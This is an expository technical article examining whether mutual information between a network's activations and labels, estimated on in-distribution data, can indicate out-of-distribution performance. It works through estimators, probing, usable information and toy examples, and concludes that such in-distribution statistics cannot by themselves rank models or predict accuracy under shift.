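# Mutual information between activations and labels as an indicator of out-of-distribution generalisation

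## What the proposal claims and the ideas it rests on

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input such as a photograph into a prediction. The mutual information between the activations and the correct labels measures, in bits, how much the activations reveal about the labels. The proposal is to compute this quantity on data like the training data and use it as an indicator of how well the network will do on data of a different kind. The method is attractive because it requires no data from the setting where the network will eventually be used.

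People often have to choose a model before anyone has labelled data from the place where it will be used. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical imaging system trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai that a developer would like to install in Guangzhou, where the hospitals can at least supply unlabelled images. The developer of a self-driving car may have only records of past driving, and little idea of the roads, weather and traffic rules the car will meet. Without data from the new setting, a developer can only look for properties of the model or its training data that correlate with good performance elsewhere. The survey covers four such properties, which do not include label information: how well the model performs on the worst-off part of the training population, how much the data must change before the model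 fails, how consistent what it has learned is across several data sources, and how flat the training loss is around its weights.

Two models can behave identically on every available test while using different mechanisms, one sound and one brittle. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that studying internal mechanisms could predict failures before they occur. Lee, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is far off, as none of the four families of methods they rate is at once falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on frozen activations, as reproducible but only "maybe" predictive. That rating matters for label information because probes are one way to estimate it.

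### Cows, grass and kinds of shift

The activations of one layer together form a representation, Z. The network's final layer, its head, converts Z into a prediction of the label Y. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) splits a model in the same way, into an encoder that maps the input X to Z and a classifier that maps Z to Y. Errors can arise because the encoder discards information needed to predict Y, or because the classifier applies a rule to Z that no longer holds.

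Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The usual example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which showed that software that recognised cows on alpine pasture missed or misclassified cows on a beach. The paper's main data were pictures of wild animals from twenty camera traps (automatic cameras), and classifiers trained on a handful of locations did poorly at new ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains why this happens. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can solve the task by detecting grass. A network may also make the opposite error and label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

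The cow's shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same under the shift considered. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes with the setting. Zhao (2026) gives a toy model of this in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Every input has two parts, X_core and X_spur. The label is +1 or −1 and always equals the sign of X_core. X_spur equals the label with probability p_e, where e is the environment the example comes from. If p_e is large in the training environments, ordinary training may produce a model that relies on X_spur because it is easier to use. If p_e is also the same in all of them, the instability of X_spur can't be detected from the data, and in a new environment with a small p_e, X_spur usually differs from the label.

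"Spurious" is therefore a relative term. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that people judge a correlation spurious by its function, and that no fixed statistical criterion determines whether it is spurious. Grass is a useful feature for a system that will only see pastures. This limits what any statistic of ID data from a single source can do, because the data doesn't contain the shift that makes the feature spurious.

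Models pretrained on very broad data still rely on misleading cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on existing benchmarks and kept 124 that they could trace to such a cue, for example ski poles held by someone who is only walking. They generated ten new images with each cue and tested 15 vision-language models on them. Accuracy ranged from 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Random guessing on the new images would have scored about 41%. The selection exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because they kept only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still warns that large vision-language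 models may answer from the background when the object is absent or ambiguous.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. For example, new photographs may contain more beaches, while a cow is still labelled a cow. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) itself. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts from household attributes whether a family receives food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so two households with identical attributes can have different labels in different states. Reddy and colleagues add that an unrecorded factor that influences both inputs and labels can produce both kinds of shift together. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, covariate shift dominates in image and text data, while concept shift is common in tabular data,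 which often omits relevant variables.

The kind of shift also depends on whether one conditions on the input or on the representation. The move from pasture to beach is a covariate shift given the whole photograph, but a concept shift given a representation Z that has kept only the grass, because the same value of Z now goes with different labels. Federici and colleagues show this more generally with an input made of two parts, where discarding one can remove concept shift and discarding the other can increase it.

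OOD generalisation, the ability to predict correctly on OOD data, differs from OOD detection, the ability to recognise that an input is OOD so that the system can abstain or pass the case to a person. Zhao gives the example of a medical classifier that declines every image from a new scanner. It is very accurate on the images it accepts but useless to the clinic that bought the scanner. The two abilities also depend on different information. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) shows that a given level of detection performance requires the representation to hold a minimum amount of information about the domain, meaning where the input came from. A representation may hold a lot of information about the domain and little about the label, or the reverse.

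### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a label Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where the sum runs over the possible labels. If half of a set of photographs show a cow, then H(Y) = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. The mutual information between a representation and the label is

I(Z;Y) = Σ P(z,y) log₂ [ P(z,y) / (P(z) P(y)) ] = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

The right-hand form is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains after Z is observed. It is zero if Z and Y are independent, and it cannot exceed H(Y).

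Suppose that Z is a single yes-or-no feature, the presence of grass, and that it matches the cow label in 90% of photographs, with mismatches equally frequent in both directions. Grass with a cow then has probability 0.45, no grass with no cow has 0.45, and each mismatch has 0.05. Under independence all four would have 0.25. So

I(Z;Y) = 0.9 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits.

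The other form gives the same answer. In a university lecture, *Channel Capacity*, Roweis (2005) writes the remaining uncertainty for a bit that flips with probability f as f log(1/f) + (1−f) log(1/(1−f)). At f = 0.1 this is 0.47 bits, and subtracting it from the original 1 bit leaves 0.53 bits.

Mutual information does not rise in proportion to accuracy. A feature that matches the label 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits, and one that matches it 99% of the time carries 0.92. Mutual information also doesn't show the direction of the relationship. A feature that matches the label 10% of the time carries 0.53 bits, the same as one that matches it 90% of the time, because someone who knew about the reversal could predict the opposite label. If grass matched the cow label in 90% of training photographs but in 10% of photographs from a new place, it would carry the same amount of information about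 the label in both, while the accuracy of a head that relies on grass would fall from 90% to 10%.

A harder problem for the proposal is that two networks can have the same label information on ID data and generalise differently, even without a reversal. For example, one network's representation might record grass and another's might record the animal's shape, rather crudely, so that each matches the label in 90% of the training photographs. Both representations then have 0.53 bits of label information on ID data, but on beach photographs the network that records grass fails while the other performs as well as before. Anyone defending label information as an indicator has to give some reason to think that such pairs are uncommon, or that something measurable distinguishes the two networks.

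Mutual information can also express the size of a shift. Federici and colleagues introduce a variable T that marks whether an example belongs to the training or the test data, and obtain

I(X,Y; T) = I(X; T) + I(Y; T | X).

The left side is the total shift, the information that an input and its label together give about T, the set they belong to. I(X;T) is the covariate shift, and I(Y;T | X) is the concept shift, the information the label still gives about T once the input is known. I(Y;T | Z) is the corresponding concept shift for the representation Z. None of these terms can be estimated from training data alone, because T never varies there.

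### Four quantities with similar names

A claim that "mutual information" is associated with good generalisation may refer to any of four quantities, which differ in the variables they relate and the data they need. For choosing a model in advance, an intrinsic indicator is a number computed from only the model and in-distribution (ID) data.

| Quantity | Relates | Data needed | Intrinsic? |
|---|---|---|---|
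| Label information on ID data | representation and label | ID examples with labels | yes |
| Information among neurons | one unit's activation and another's | ID examples, no labels | yes |
| Input information, I(X;Z) | representation and input | ID examples, no labels | yes |
| Label information on OOD data | representation and label | OOD examples with labels | no |

In its strict form, the proposal uses only label information measured on ID data. Reddy and colleagues call I(Z;Y) the "informativeness" of features, and they define a separate version conditional on the environment. The symbol alone does not specify which distribution the examples come from, which causes much confusion. Federici and colleagues avoid this by adding a subscript for training or test data to every such term. They also write that an encoder that loses less label information on training data will generally lose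 less on test data too, because "the same features are usually informative for both train and test distributions". The strict proposal relies on this holding, but in the example of the cow on the beach it fails for at least one feature, the grass.

Mutual information between neurons does not involve labels. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022) argues for intrinsic evaluation of networks, and computes the entropy of each neuron's activation and the mutual information between pairs of neurons. Two neurons can be highly redundant whether or not either is related to the label. Evidence that redundancy tracks generalisation is therefore not evidence about I(Z;Y), even though both are measures of mutual information.

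Input information, I(X;Z), measures how much information about the input the representation retains, including details irrelevant to the label, such as the clouds above the pasture. Some researchers have argued that training reduces I(X;Z) and that this compression explains why networks generalise. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) restates that I(X;Z) is infinite in a network without randomness when the data are continuous, so an estimate of it has no finite true value to approach. Certain kinds of noise inside the network make it finite. Label information avoids this particular problem when there are finitely many labels, because it cannot exceed H(Y).

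Label information on OOD data is computed with the same formula as the strict proposal but is used to answer a different question. *CGRL* (2026), which presents a training method for data structured as networks of linked items, tracks the mutual information between representations and true labels during training, under both covariate and concept shift. It treats large fluctuations as a symptom of trouble, but cautions that a steady curve may simply mean the representation is uniformly weak, so the level has to be considered too. This is a reasonable way to diagnose what a method does to a model. But a developer who has labels from the shifted data can measure accuracy on them directly and does not need an indicator, and a good result with this quantity does not support the version computed on ID data.

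### What an indicator would have to do

"Indicator" can mean several things, some harder to satisfy than others. The least demanding is a way to rank models. A developer who wants to know which of ten candidate networks will do best after the shift only needs a measure that puts them in roughly the right order. Yu and colleagues point to this use when they suggest that evaluation can help to pick a suitable model from a pool when retraining is too expensive or data too scarce.

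Predicting an accuracy is much harder. It requires converting bits into a figure such as "82% correct in Guangzhou", and the conversion cannot be the same for every target, because a given network has one value of label information on its ID data but its accuracy differs between a mild shift and a severe one. The prediction therefore needs some further knowledge of the target, even if only unlabelled inputs.

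An alarm needs less precision. It requires only a threshold, and the developer holds a model back for further tests if its value falls on the wrong side. An alarm assesses the whole model before anyone uses it, whereas OOD detection assesses single inputs while a system is running. An alarm's usefulness depends on how often it flags models that would have been fine and how many bad ones it misses. With label information, a low value is the natural trigger, because no head can recover information that the representation lacks. A high value gives much weaker assurance, as the example of the network that records grass shows.

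In each of these uses, the mutual information estimate has to add information beyond ID accuracy, which every developer already has. Yu and colleagues observe that a larger network trained on the same data tends to do better on both ID and OOD data. Almost any quantity that rises with ID accuracy will therefore show some correlation with OOD accuracy across networks of different sizes. Yu and colleagues want evaluations to separate ID performance from OOD performance, but they doubt that the gap between the two accuracies is the right measure, because a strong penalty on large weights can narrow it merely by making the model worse on ID data.

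This objection applies especially to label information. In the 90% example, anyone who knows the grass rule's accuracy and that its errors are balanced between the classes can calculate the 0.53 bits without examining the network. Even a low value is partly redundant as a warning, since a representation with little label information also limits accuracy on ID data, where the developer would notice. Accuracy does not determine label information when errors fall unevenly across the classes, or when the activations contain label information that the head does not use. In those cases, a measurement inside the network could reveal something that a test score on ID data does not.

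## How label information is measured, and what the number can show

A developer can't compute I(Z;Y) directly, because its definition contains unknown probabilities. The developer must estimate it from a list of examples, each with its activations Z and label Y. With ten classes and several thousand examples, counting the labels gives an accurate estimate of H(Y). Counting doesn't work for the activations, because one layer may have 512 of them, each able to take almost any value, so no two examples share the same Z.

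### Binning and nearest neighbours

Binning creates repeats artificially. The developer cuts the range of each activation into intervals and treats all values within an interval as equal, which divides the space of activations into cells. If n(i,j) of the N examples lie in cell i and have label j, and n(i) and n(j) are the totals for that cell and that label, the estimate is

I(Z;Y) ≈ Σ (n(i,j)/N) log₂ [ N·n(i,j) / (n(i)·n(j)) ].

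Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, identify two sources of error in estimating mutual information from counts in cells. Wide cells blur the relation between the variables, and the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities. For well-behaved distributions, the estimate converges on the true value, but only if the number of examples grows without limit before the cells shrink.

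With a fixed number of examples, using small cells can badly inflate the estimate. Splitting each of 20 activations into two intervals, high and low, makes 2²⁰ cells, a little over a million. If 10,000 examples are spread evenly over them, about 99% of the examples are alone in their cells. A cell with one example contains one label, so the labels look perfectly predictable from Z and the estimate is close to H(Y), even if the labels have been shuffled at random.

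Kraskov and colleagues replace the fixed cells with distances. Their method, which they derive for two continuous variables, has three steps. For each example, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two examples is the larger of their distance in Z and their distance in Y. Then count how many examples lie closer than that in Z alone (n_Z) and in Y alone (n_Y). Finally, average over all the examples:

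I(Z;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_Z + 1) + ψ(n_Y + 1)⟩.

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the result is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). If the variables are independent, many examples are close in one and far apart in the other, so the counts are large and the estimate falls towards zero. Using one distance for all the counts makes the errors partly cancel. Unlike binning, the method gave zero for independent variables in simulations under every distribution that Kraskov and colleagues tried. They conjecture that this holds in general but could not prove it.

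Class labels are discrete, so there is no meaningful distance between "cow" and "sheep". *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends nearest-neighbour estimation to data that combine discrete variables, such as labels, with continuous ones, such as activations. For each example, the method finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour of the same class, then counts the examples of any class within that distance. If the classes occupy separate regions, the count includes only members of the same class, and the estimate is about the label entropy, H(Y). If ten equally common classes are thoroughly mixed, the count is about ten times k and the estimate is about zero.

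All these methods work less well as the number of activations grows. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) give a rough argument that an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K examples, where A is the range of each variable, a is the size of the distribution's finest detail, and K is the total number of dimensions. Even with A/a = 3 and 20 activations, (A/a)^K is about 3.5 billion. The paper puts the practical limit of the classical methods at around ten dimensions.

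This argument assumes that the data fill the space, and the activations of a trained network may not. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) trained a network to summarise each photograph in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, as 16 numbers. They used the classes to pair photographs so that they would know the true mutual information between paired photographs. The Kraskov method's estimate was within 0.01 nats of the true value at every level of mutual information they tried. With 512 numbers per photograph, the method did not finish in the time allowed. A second nearest-neighbour method, run on the 16-number summaries, had an error equal to the true value at every level, as if it had returned zero.

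### What a probe's errors prove

For class labels there is a more direct route. In I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z), only the second term is hard to obtain, and a probe gives an upper limit on it. The probe outputs a probability q(y | z) for each class, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y | z) over examples outside its training set, with y the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive the limit by writing the true probability p as q multiplied by p/q:

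H(Y | Z) = E[−log₂ p(y | z)] = E[−log₂ q(y | z)] − E[log₂ (p(y | z) / q(y | z))].

The first term on the right is the probe's cross-entropy. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Therefore

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's held-out cross-entropy),

and the shortfall is exactly that average divergence.

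The bound can fall well below the true value, as the grass feature that matches the cow label in 90% of photographs illustrates. A probe that assigns probability 0.9 to "cow" when it finds grass, and 0.9 to "not cow" when it doesn't, has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so the bound equals the true value of 0.53 bits. A probe that makes the same guesses with probability 0.99 is right equally often, but its confident mistakes raise the cross-entropy to 0.68 bits and lower the bound to 0.32 bits. At a probability of 0.999, the bound is practically zero. A developer who ranks two networks by this bound may therefore be ranking their probes by calibration.

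The cross-entropy must be measured on held-out examples, because a large probe can memorise its training examples and their labels, which brings its cross-entropy on them close to zero whatever the activations contain. Held-out measurements still have sampling error. The inequality holds for the expected cross-entropy, so the estimate from a particular test set can exceed the true information by chance.

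The difference between two lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the difference between the true values. If one network's bound is 2.9 bits and another's is 3.0, the first may still hold more label information. Pimentel and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, with a control that keeps only the word itself. BERT's representation must hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the control does, because the control can be computed from that representation. Yet BERT had the higher estimate in only five of the eleven languages they studied.

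### The choice of probe

Pimentel and colleagues advise using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter bound. This contradicts the custom of preferring simple probes, which researchers adopted because they feared that a complex probe would learn the task by itself. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also ranks probes by held-out cross-entropy, but concedes that this fits poorly with its aim of finding where in a representation a property is encoded. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends comparing against a randomised control instead of using cross-entropy alone.

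A powerful probe is suitable for estimating I(Z;Y) itself. But the information that a network's head could extract is often more relevant for predicting what the network will do, and a head is usually much simpler than the best probe.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this dependence into a definition. Choose a family V of predictors, for example all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach:

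H_V(Y | Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y | z)].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input, and the usable information is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

The predictor family V must include the option of ignoring Z, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals I(Z;Y). For class labels, if V can reproduce the class frequencies, then H_V(Y) = H(Y), and enlarging V never lowers the usable information. The notation has an arrow because usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on which variable predicts the other.

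Usable information can depend heavily on the family of probes. Suppose that a layer has two activations, each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the other, and that the photograph shows a cow exactly when the two signs agree. The two activations together determine the label, so I(Z;Y) is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than predict 50% every time, because each activation alone is unrelated to the label, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. A probe with one hidden layer can compare the signs, so the usable information for such probes is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation that encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form may have high total but low usable information. A reported value of label information is therefore hard to interpret unless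 its author also describes the probe.

Usable information still doesn't measure how much data the probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this by treating probing as sending a message. Alice has the activations and labels of n examples, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With a probe, she can encode each label in −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the probe gives that label, so better predictions make the message shorter. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message also needs enough bits for him to reconstruct it.

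The online code accounts for the probe's complexity indirectly. Alice sends a small first block of labels using log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. The total code is short if the probe learns to predict well from few examples. The variational code instead accounts for the probe's weights explicitly, by adding the divergence between a fitted distribution over the weights and one that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these codes as the two standard methods.

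Voita and Titov compared probe accuracy with description length on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained a probe to predict parts of speech and, for comparison, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only memorise. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). As expected, the description length under the online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones, or 0.18 and 0.32 bits per word over about 950,000 words. They repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the random tags never had the shorter description length.

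I(Z;Y) limits how far the labels can be compressed, but description length also includes the extra bits needed to learn to predict the labels from the activations, so it is not an estimate of I(Z;Y). These extra bits add less per example as the dataset grows, so two networks are comparable on this measure only if the developer uses the same number of examples for both.

### What processing can and cannot do to label information

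The data-processing inequality states that no computation on a variable can increase its information about another. If one layer computes its activations Z₂ entirely from those of the layer before, Z₁, then

I(Z₂;Y) ≤ I(Z₁;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Here Z₁ has to include everything the later layer receives. If a connection bypasses the earlier layer, as in many modern networks, the later layer's activations may carry more information about the label than Z₁ does, though neither can carry more than I(X;Y).

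Label information therefore tends to be highest in the raw pixels, where it is least useful. When a probe does better on a later layer than on an earlier one that feeds it, the network has made existing label information easier for that probe to extract, without adding any. In the two-sign example, a next layer that multiplies the activations together would raise the information usable by linear probes from 0 to 1 bit, while I(Z;Y) would stay at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues consider this departure from the data-processing inequality an advantage of their definition, because the purpose of representation learning is to make information usable.

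The second property follows from the first. If a transformation is invertible, meaning the original activations can be recovered from the new ones, neither version can hold more label information than the other, so the two amounts are equal. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of lossless encryption. Encrypting every photograph leaves the mutual information between photographs and labels unchanged, although no ordinary classifier could then predict the labels.

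Pimentel and colleagues point out that if BERT gives different sentences different representations, which they consider a very mild assumption, its representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. This argument doesn't require BERT to be trained. Similarly, a network with random weights that never maps two different photographs to the same activations keeps all the label information in the photographs, so it has the same I(Z;Y) as a well-trained network that also keeps them distinct. Taken literally, I(Z;Y) is therefore a very poor measure of what training has achieved, although in practice rounding and layers that discard detail make it differ between some of these networks.

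Measurements made with probes distinguish trained from random networks because probes have limited power. Voita and Titov replaced the weights of ELMo above its lowest layer with random ones. On a part-of-speech dataset, a probe on the first randomised layer reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% in the trained model, and the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Results like this support comparing networks by usable information or description length, but not by I(Z;Y) in the strict sense, even when a paper uses that symbol for its estimate.

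### Why accurate models have nearly the same label information

The third property is the ceiling of H(Y), which for ten equally likely classes is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. An accurate network must come close to that ceiling, and Fano's inequality gives the minimum. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use it to show that low mutual information forces a high error rate. Read in the other direction, it shows that a low error rate forces high mutual information. For any predictor that works from Z, with error rate e and K classes,

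I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The term h(e) is the uncertainty about whether a given prediction is wrong. The last term is the most uncertainty that can remain about which of the other classes is correct when it is wrong.

At 99% accuracy, e is 0.01 and the minimum is 3.32 − 0.08 − 0.03 = 3.21 bits. Two networks that both reach 99% on ID data must therefore each have between 3.21 and 3.32 bits of label information, so their values can differ by at most 0.11 bits, however much the networks differ on OOD data. At 88% accuracy the minimum is 3.32 − 0.53 − 0.38 = 2.41 bits, which leaves a range of 0.91 bits. Label information can therefore vary more between models when the models are mediocre or the task is difficult.

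An experiment by Murali and colleagues shows that differences within the remaining range can be a poor guide to OOD generalisation. They placed one picture above another and trained a standard image network to classify the combined image. The lower picture, a coat or a dress, was the core feature. The upper picture was the spurious feature and matched the label perfectly in training. In one version it was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognise, and in the other it was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder. The network trained with digits reached 99.95% accuracy on ID data, and the one trained with vehicles reached 99.12%. When Murali and colleagues then blanked out the upper picture, the first network's accuracy fell to 50.75%, about the level of guessing, while the second's fell only to 98.95%.

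With two equally common classes, label information can be at most 1 bit. By Fano's inequality, it is above 0.99 bits for the first network and above 0.92 for the second, so the network that failed has the higher guaranteed minimum. The two were trained on different images, so a developer would not have been choosing between them, but their label information alone would have given no reason to prefer the one that worked. Murali and colleagues attribute the result to ease of learning, and argue that an easy spurious feature can carry more usable information than the core feature. If so, high usable information on ID data may sometimes be a sign of poor OOD generalisation.

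### How precisely finite data can fix the number

When accurate networks can differ by only 0.11 bits, the measurement has to be very precise. A theorem that people often cite as an obstacle is in fact not the problem here. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N examples into a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a method will with probability at least 0.96 report no more than

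2 ln N + 5 nats.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. If a variable takes far more than N² equally likely values, a sample of N will probably contain no repeats. Such a sample looks the same whether the number of possible values is large or astronomically large, so a cautious method must allow for the smaller number.

With 10,000 examples, the limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits, which is ten times the maximum for ten-class labels. Even with 50 examples, the limit is 18.5 bits. The theorem matters for quantities that can reach hundreds of bits, such as some estimates of the input information, I(X;Z). Certifying 100 bits would require about 90 trillion examples.

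The guarantees that do apply to label information are still coarse. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from N examples with an error of at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N) nats

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. R measures how easily the family of predictors fits noise, and B is a limit on the size of the logarithm of any probability the predictors give. Take B = 5, which rules out probabilities below about 0.7%, along with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples. The second term alone is then 0.24 nats, or 0.35 bits, three times the whole range available to networks with 99% accuracy. Bringing it down to 0.11 bits would take about 100,000 examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors are probably much smaller.

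Benchmarks give a better idea of estimators' typical errors. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) complained in *Beyond Normal* that researchers had tested estimators mainly on normal distributions. They built a more varied set with known mutual information, including distributions with long tails and many dimensions. Foresti and colleagues later compared nearest-neighbour methods with two kinds of neural estimator, variational and generative, and found that no method was best in every case. Variational estimators train a network to tell real pairs of values from shuffled ones, then estimate mutual information from how well it does this. Generative estimators learn a model of the data.

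In the test with 512 numbers per CIFAR-10 photograph, the variational estimators were off by 0.02 to 0.03 nats when the true value was at its maximum of 2.3 nats. That is 0.03 to 0.04 bits, or about a third of the 0.11-bit range. One generative estimator, tried on the 16-number version, was off by 0.12 nats, which is more than the whole range. Another was off by 6.5 nats, nearly three times the maximum true value. On raw images of handwritten digits, even the variational estimators were off by 0.4 nats or more at the maximum. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural methods, although compression can discard information.

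To check an estimate when the true value is unknown, Abdelaleem and colleagues propose repeating it on progressively smaller subsets of the data. If the result drifts with subset size, the estimate needs to be corrected or rejected. They obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 examples with 500 dimensions, provided the dependence between the variables involves only a few underlying dimensions. The check detects too little data, but not a change in the data's distribution.

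Every probe-based estimate also assumes that the probe's training and test examples come from the same distribution. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, state this assumption for usable information and add that, with large models, training cannot be guaranteed to find the best predictor in the family. They compared product listings on Etsy from before and after the release of ChatGPT, and trained separate models for each period.

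They also use a version of the measure for single examples, which shows what goes wrong when the assumption fails. An example's score is log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the correct label, minus log₂ of the probability a predictor without any input gives to it. With the 90% grass feature, a photograph in which grass and label agree scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits, and one in which they disagree scores log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. On data like the training data, grass and label agree in nine photographs out of ten, and the average score is 0.53 bits. If a developer uses the same probe in a place where they agree in only one out of ten, the average falls to −2.0 bits. The label information there is still 0.53 bits, as in the earlier reversal example.

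## When in-distribution information constrains performance under shift

A representation usually mixes core and spurious features, and the head learns to weight each one by how well it predicts the label on ID data. A small example shows how this affects label information and accuracy. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A core feature C matches Y 90% of the time, both in training and after the shift. A spurious feature S matches Y 95% of the time in training but only 5% after the shift. C and S are independent given Y.

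### One representation, two accuracies

In training, C alone carries 0.53 bits about the label and S alone carries 0.71. If the representation Z contains both, they agree in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of examples, and the value they agree on is correct 99.4% of the time. In the other 14% they disagree, and S is right in 68% of those cases. With h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable of probability p, the remaining uncertainty is

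H(Y | Z) = 0.86 h(0.006) + 0.14 h(0.32) = 0.17 bits,

so the label information of Z is 0.83 bits.

The most accurate rule on the training data is to follow S. When the features agree, the head can use either one, and when they disagree, S is more likely to be correct. The core feature therefore never changes a prediction, although it adds 0.12 bits of information about the label. This rule is 95% accurate in training and 5% accurate after the shift.

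As with the grass feature, reversing S leaves the label information unchanged at 0.83 bits. A new head on the same representation could score 90% by using C, or 95% by predicting the opposite of S. But a developer needs labels from the new setting, or some other knowledge of it, to choose that head.

The table compares the accuracy of a head that follows S with the information S carries about the label, for different rates at which S matches the label after the shift.

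| S matches Y after the shift | Accuracy of the head | Information S carries about Y after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 75% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 25% | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 5% | 5% | 0.71 bits |

Below 50%, the information rises as the accuracy falls.

### Two deployments with the same training distribution

Suppose a developer has trained the network on C and S and could deploy it in either of two places. S still matches the label 95% of the time in the first, but only 5% of the time in the second, and the network's accuracy is 95% and 5% respectively. Any number computed from the model and the ID data is the same for both places. A predicted accuracy of 50% would be wrong by 45 percentage points in both, and any other prediction would be further off in one of them.

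Ranking fails for the same reason. A network that records only S has more label information (0.71 bits) than one that records only C (0.53 bits). It performs better where S matches the label more than 90% of the time and worse where S matches less often, so no ranking based on ID data can be right in both cases. A better estimator or a different statistic of the same data would not help, because the argument is not specific to mutual information.

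In this example, every combination of C and S occurs in training. Zhao gives a proof for inputs that never occur in training. Let A be a set of inputs with probability zero in training and positive probability in deployment, such as images from a new type of scanner. Consider two labelling rules that give the same labels outside A and opposite labels on A. Both rules produce identical training data, so a learner outputs the same predictor for both. On A, that predictor is wrong under at least one of the rules.

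Unlabelled data from the new setting would show that something has changed, since C and S agree in 86% of the training examples but only 14% after the shift, but not which feature has changed. If S had stayed reliable and C had instead fallen from 90% to 10%, every combination of C and S would have the same frequency as under the original shift. The trained head would then score 95% instead of 5%.

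In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result that knowing the whole training distribution and the new distribution of inputs is enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if some assumption about the shift fixes a unique P(Y | X) in the new setting. They illustrate this with two classes whose inputs follow overlapping bell curves. If the mixture of the two curves changes, one class may have become more common, or some inputs may have become more common while the label's dependence on the input stayed the same. Both explanations fit the same unlabelled data but imply different error rates for the classifier.

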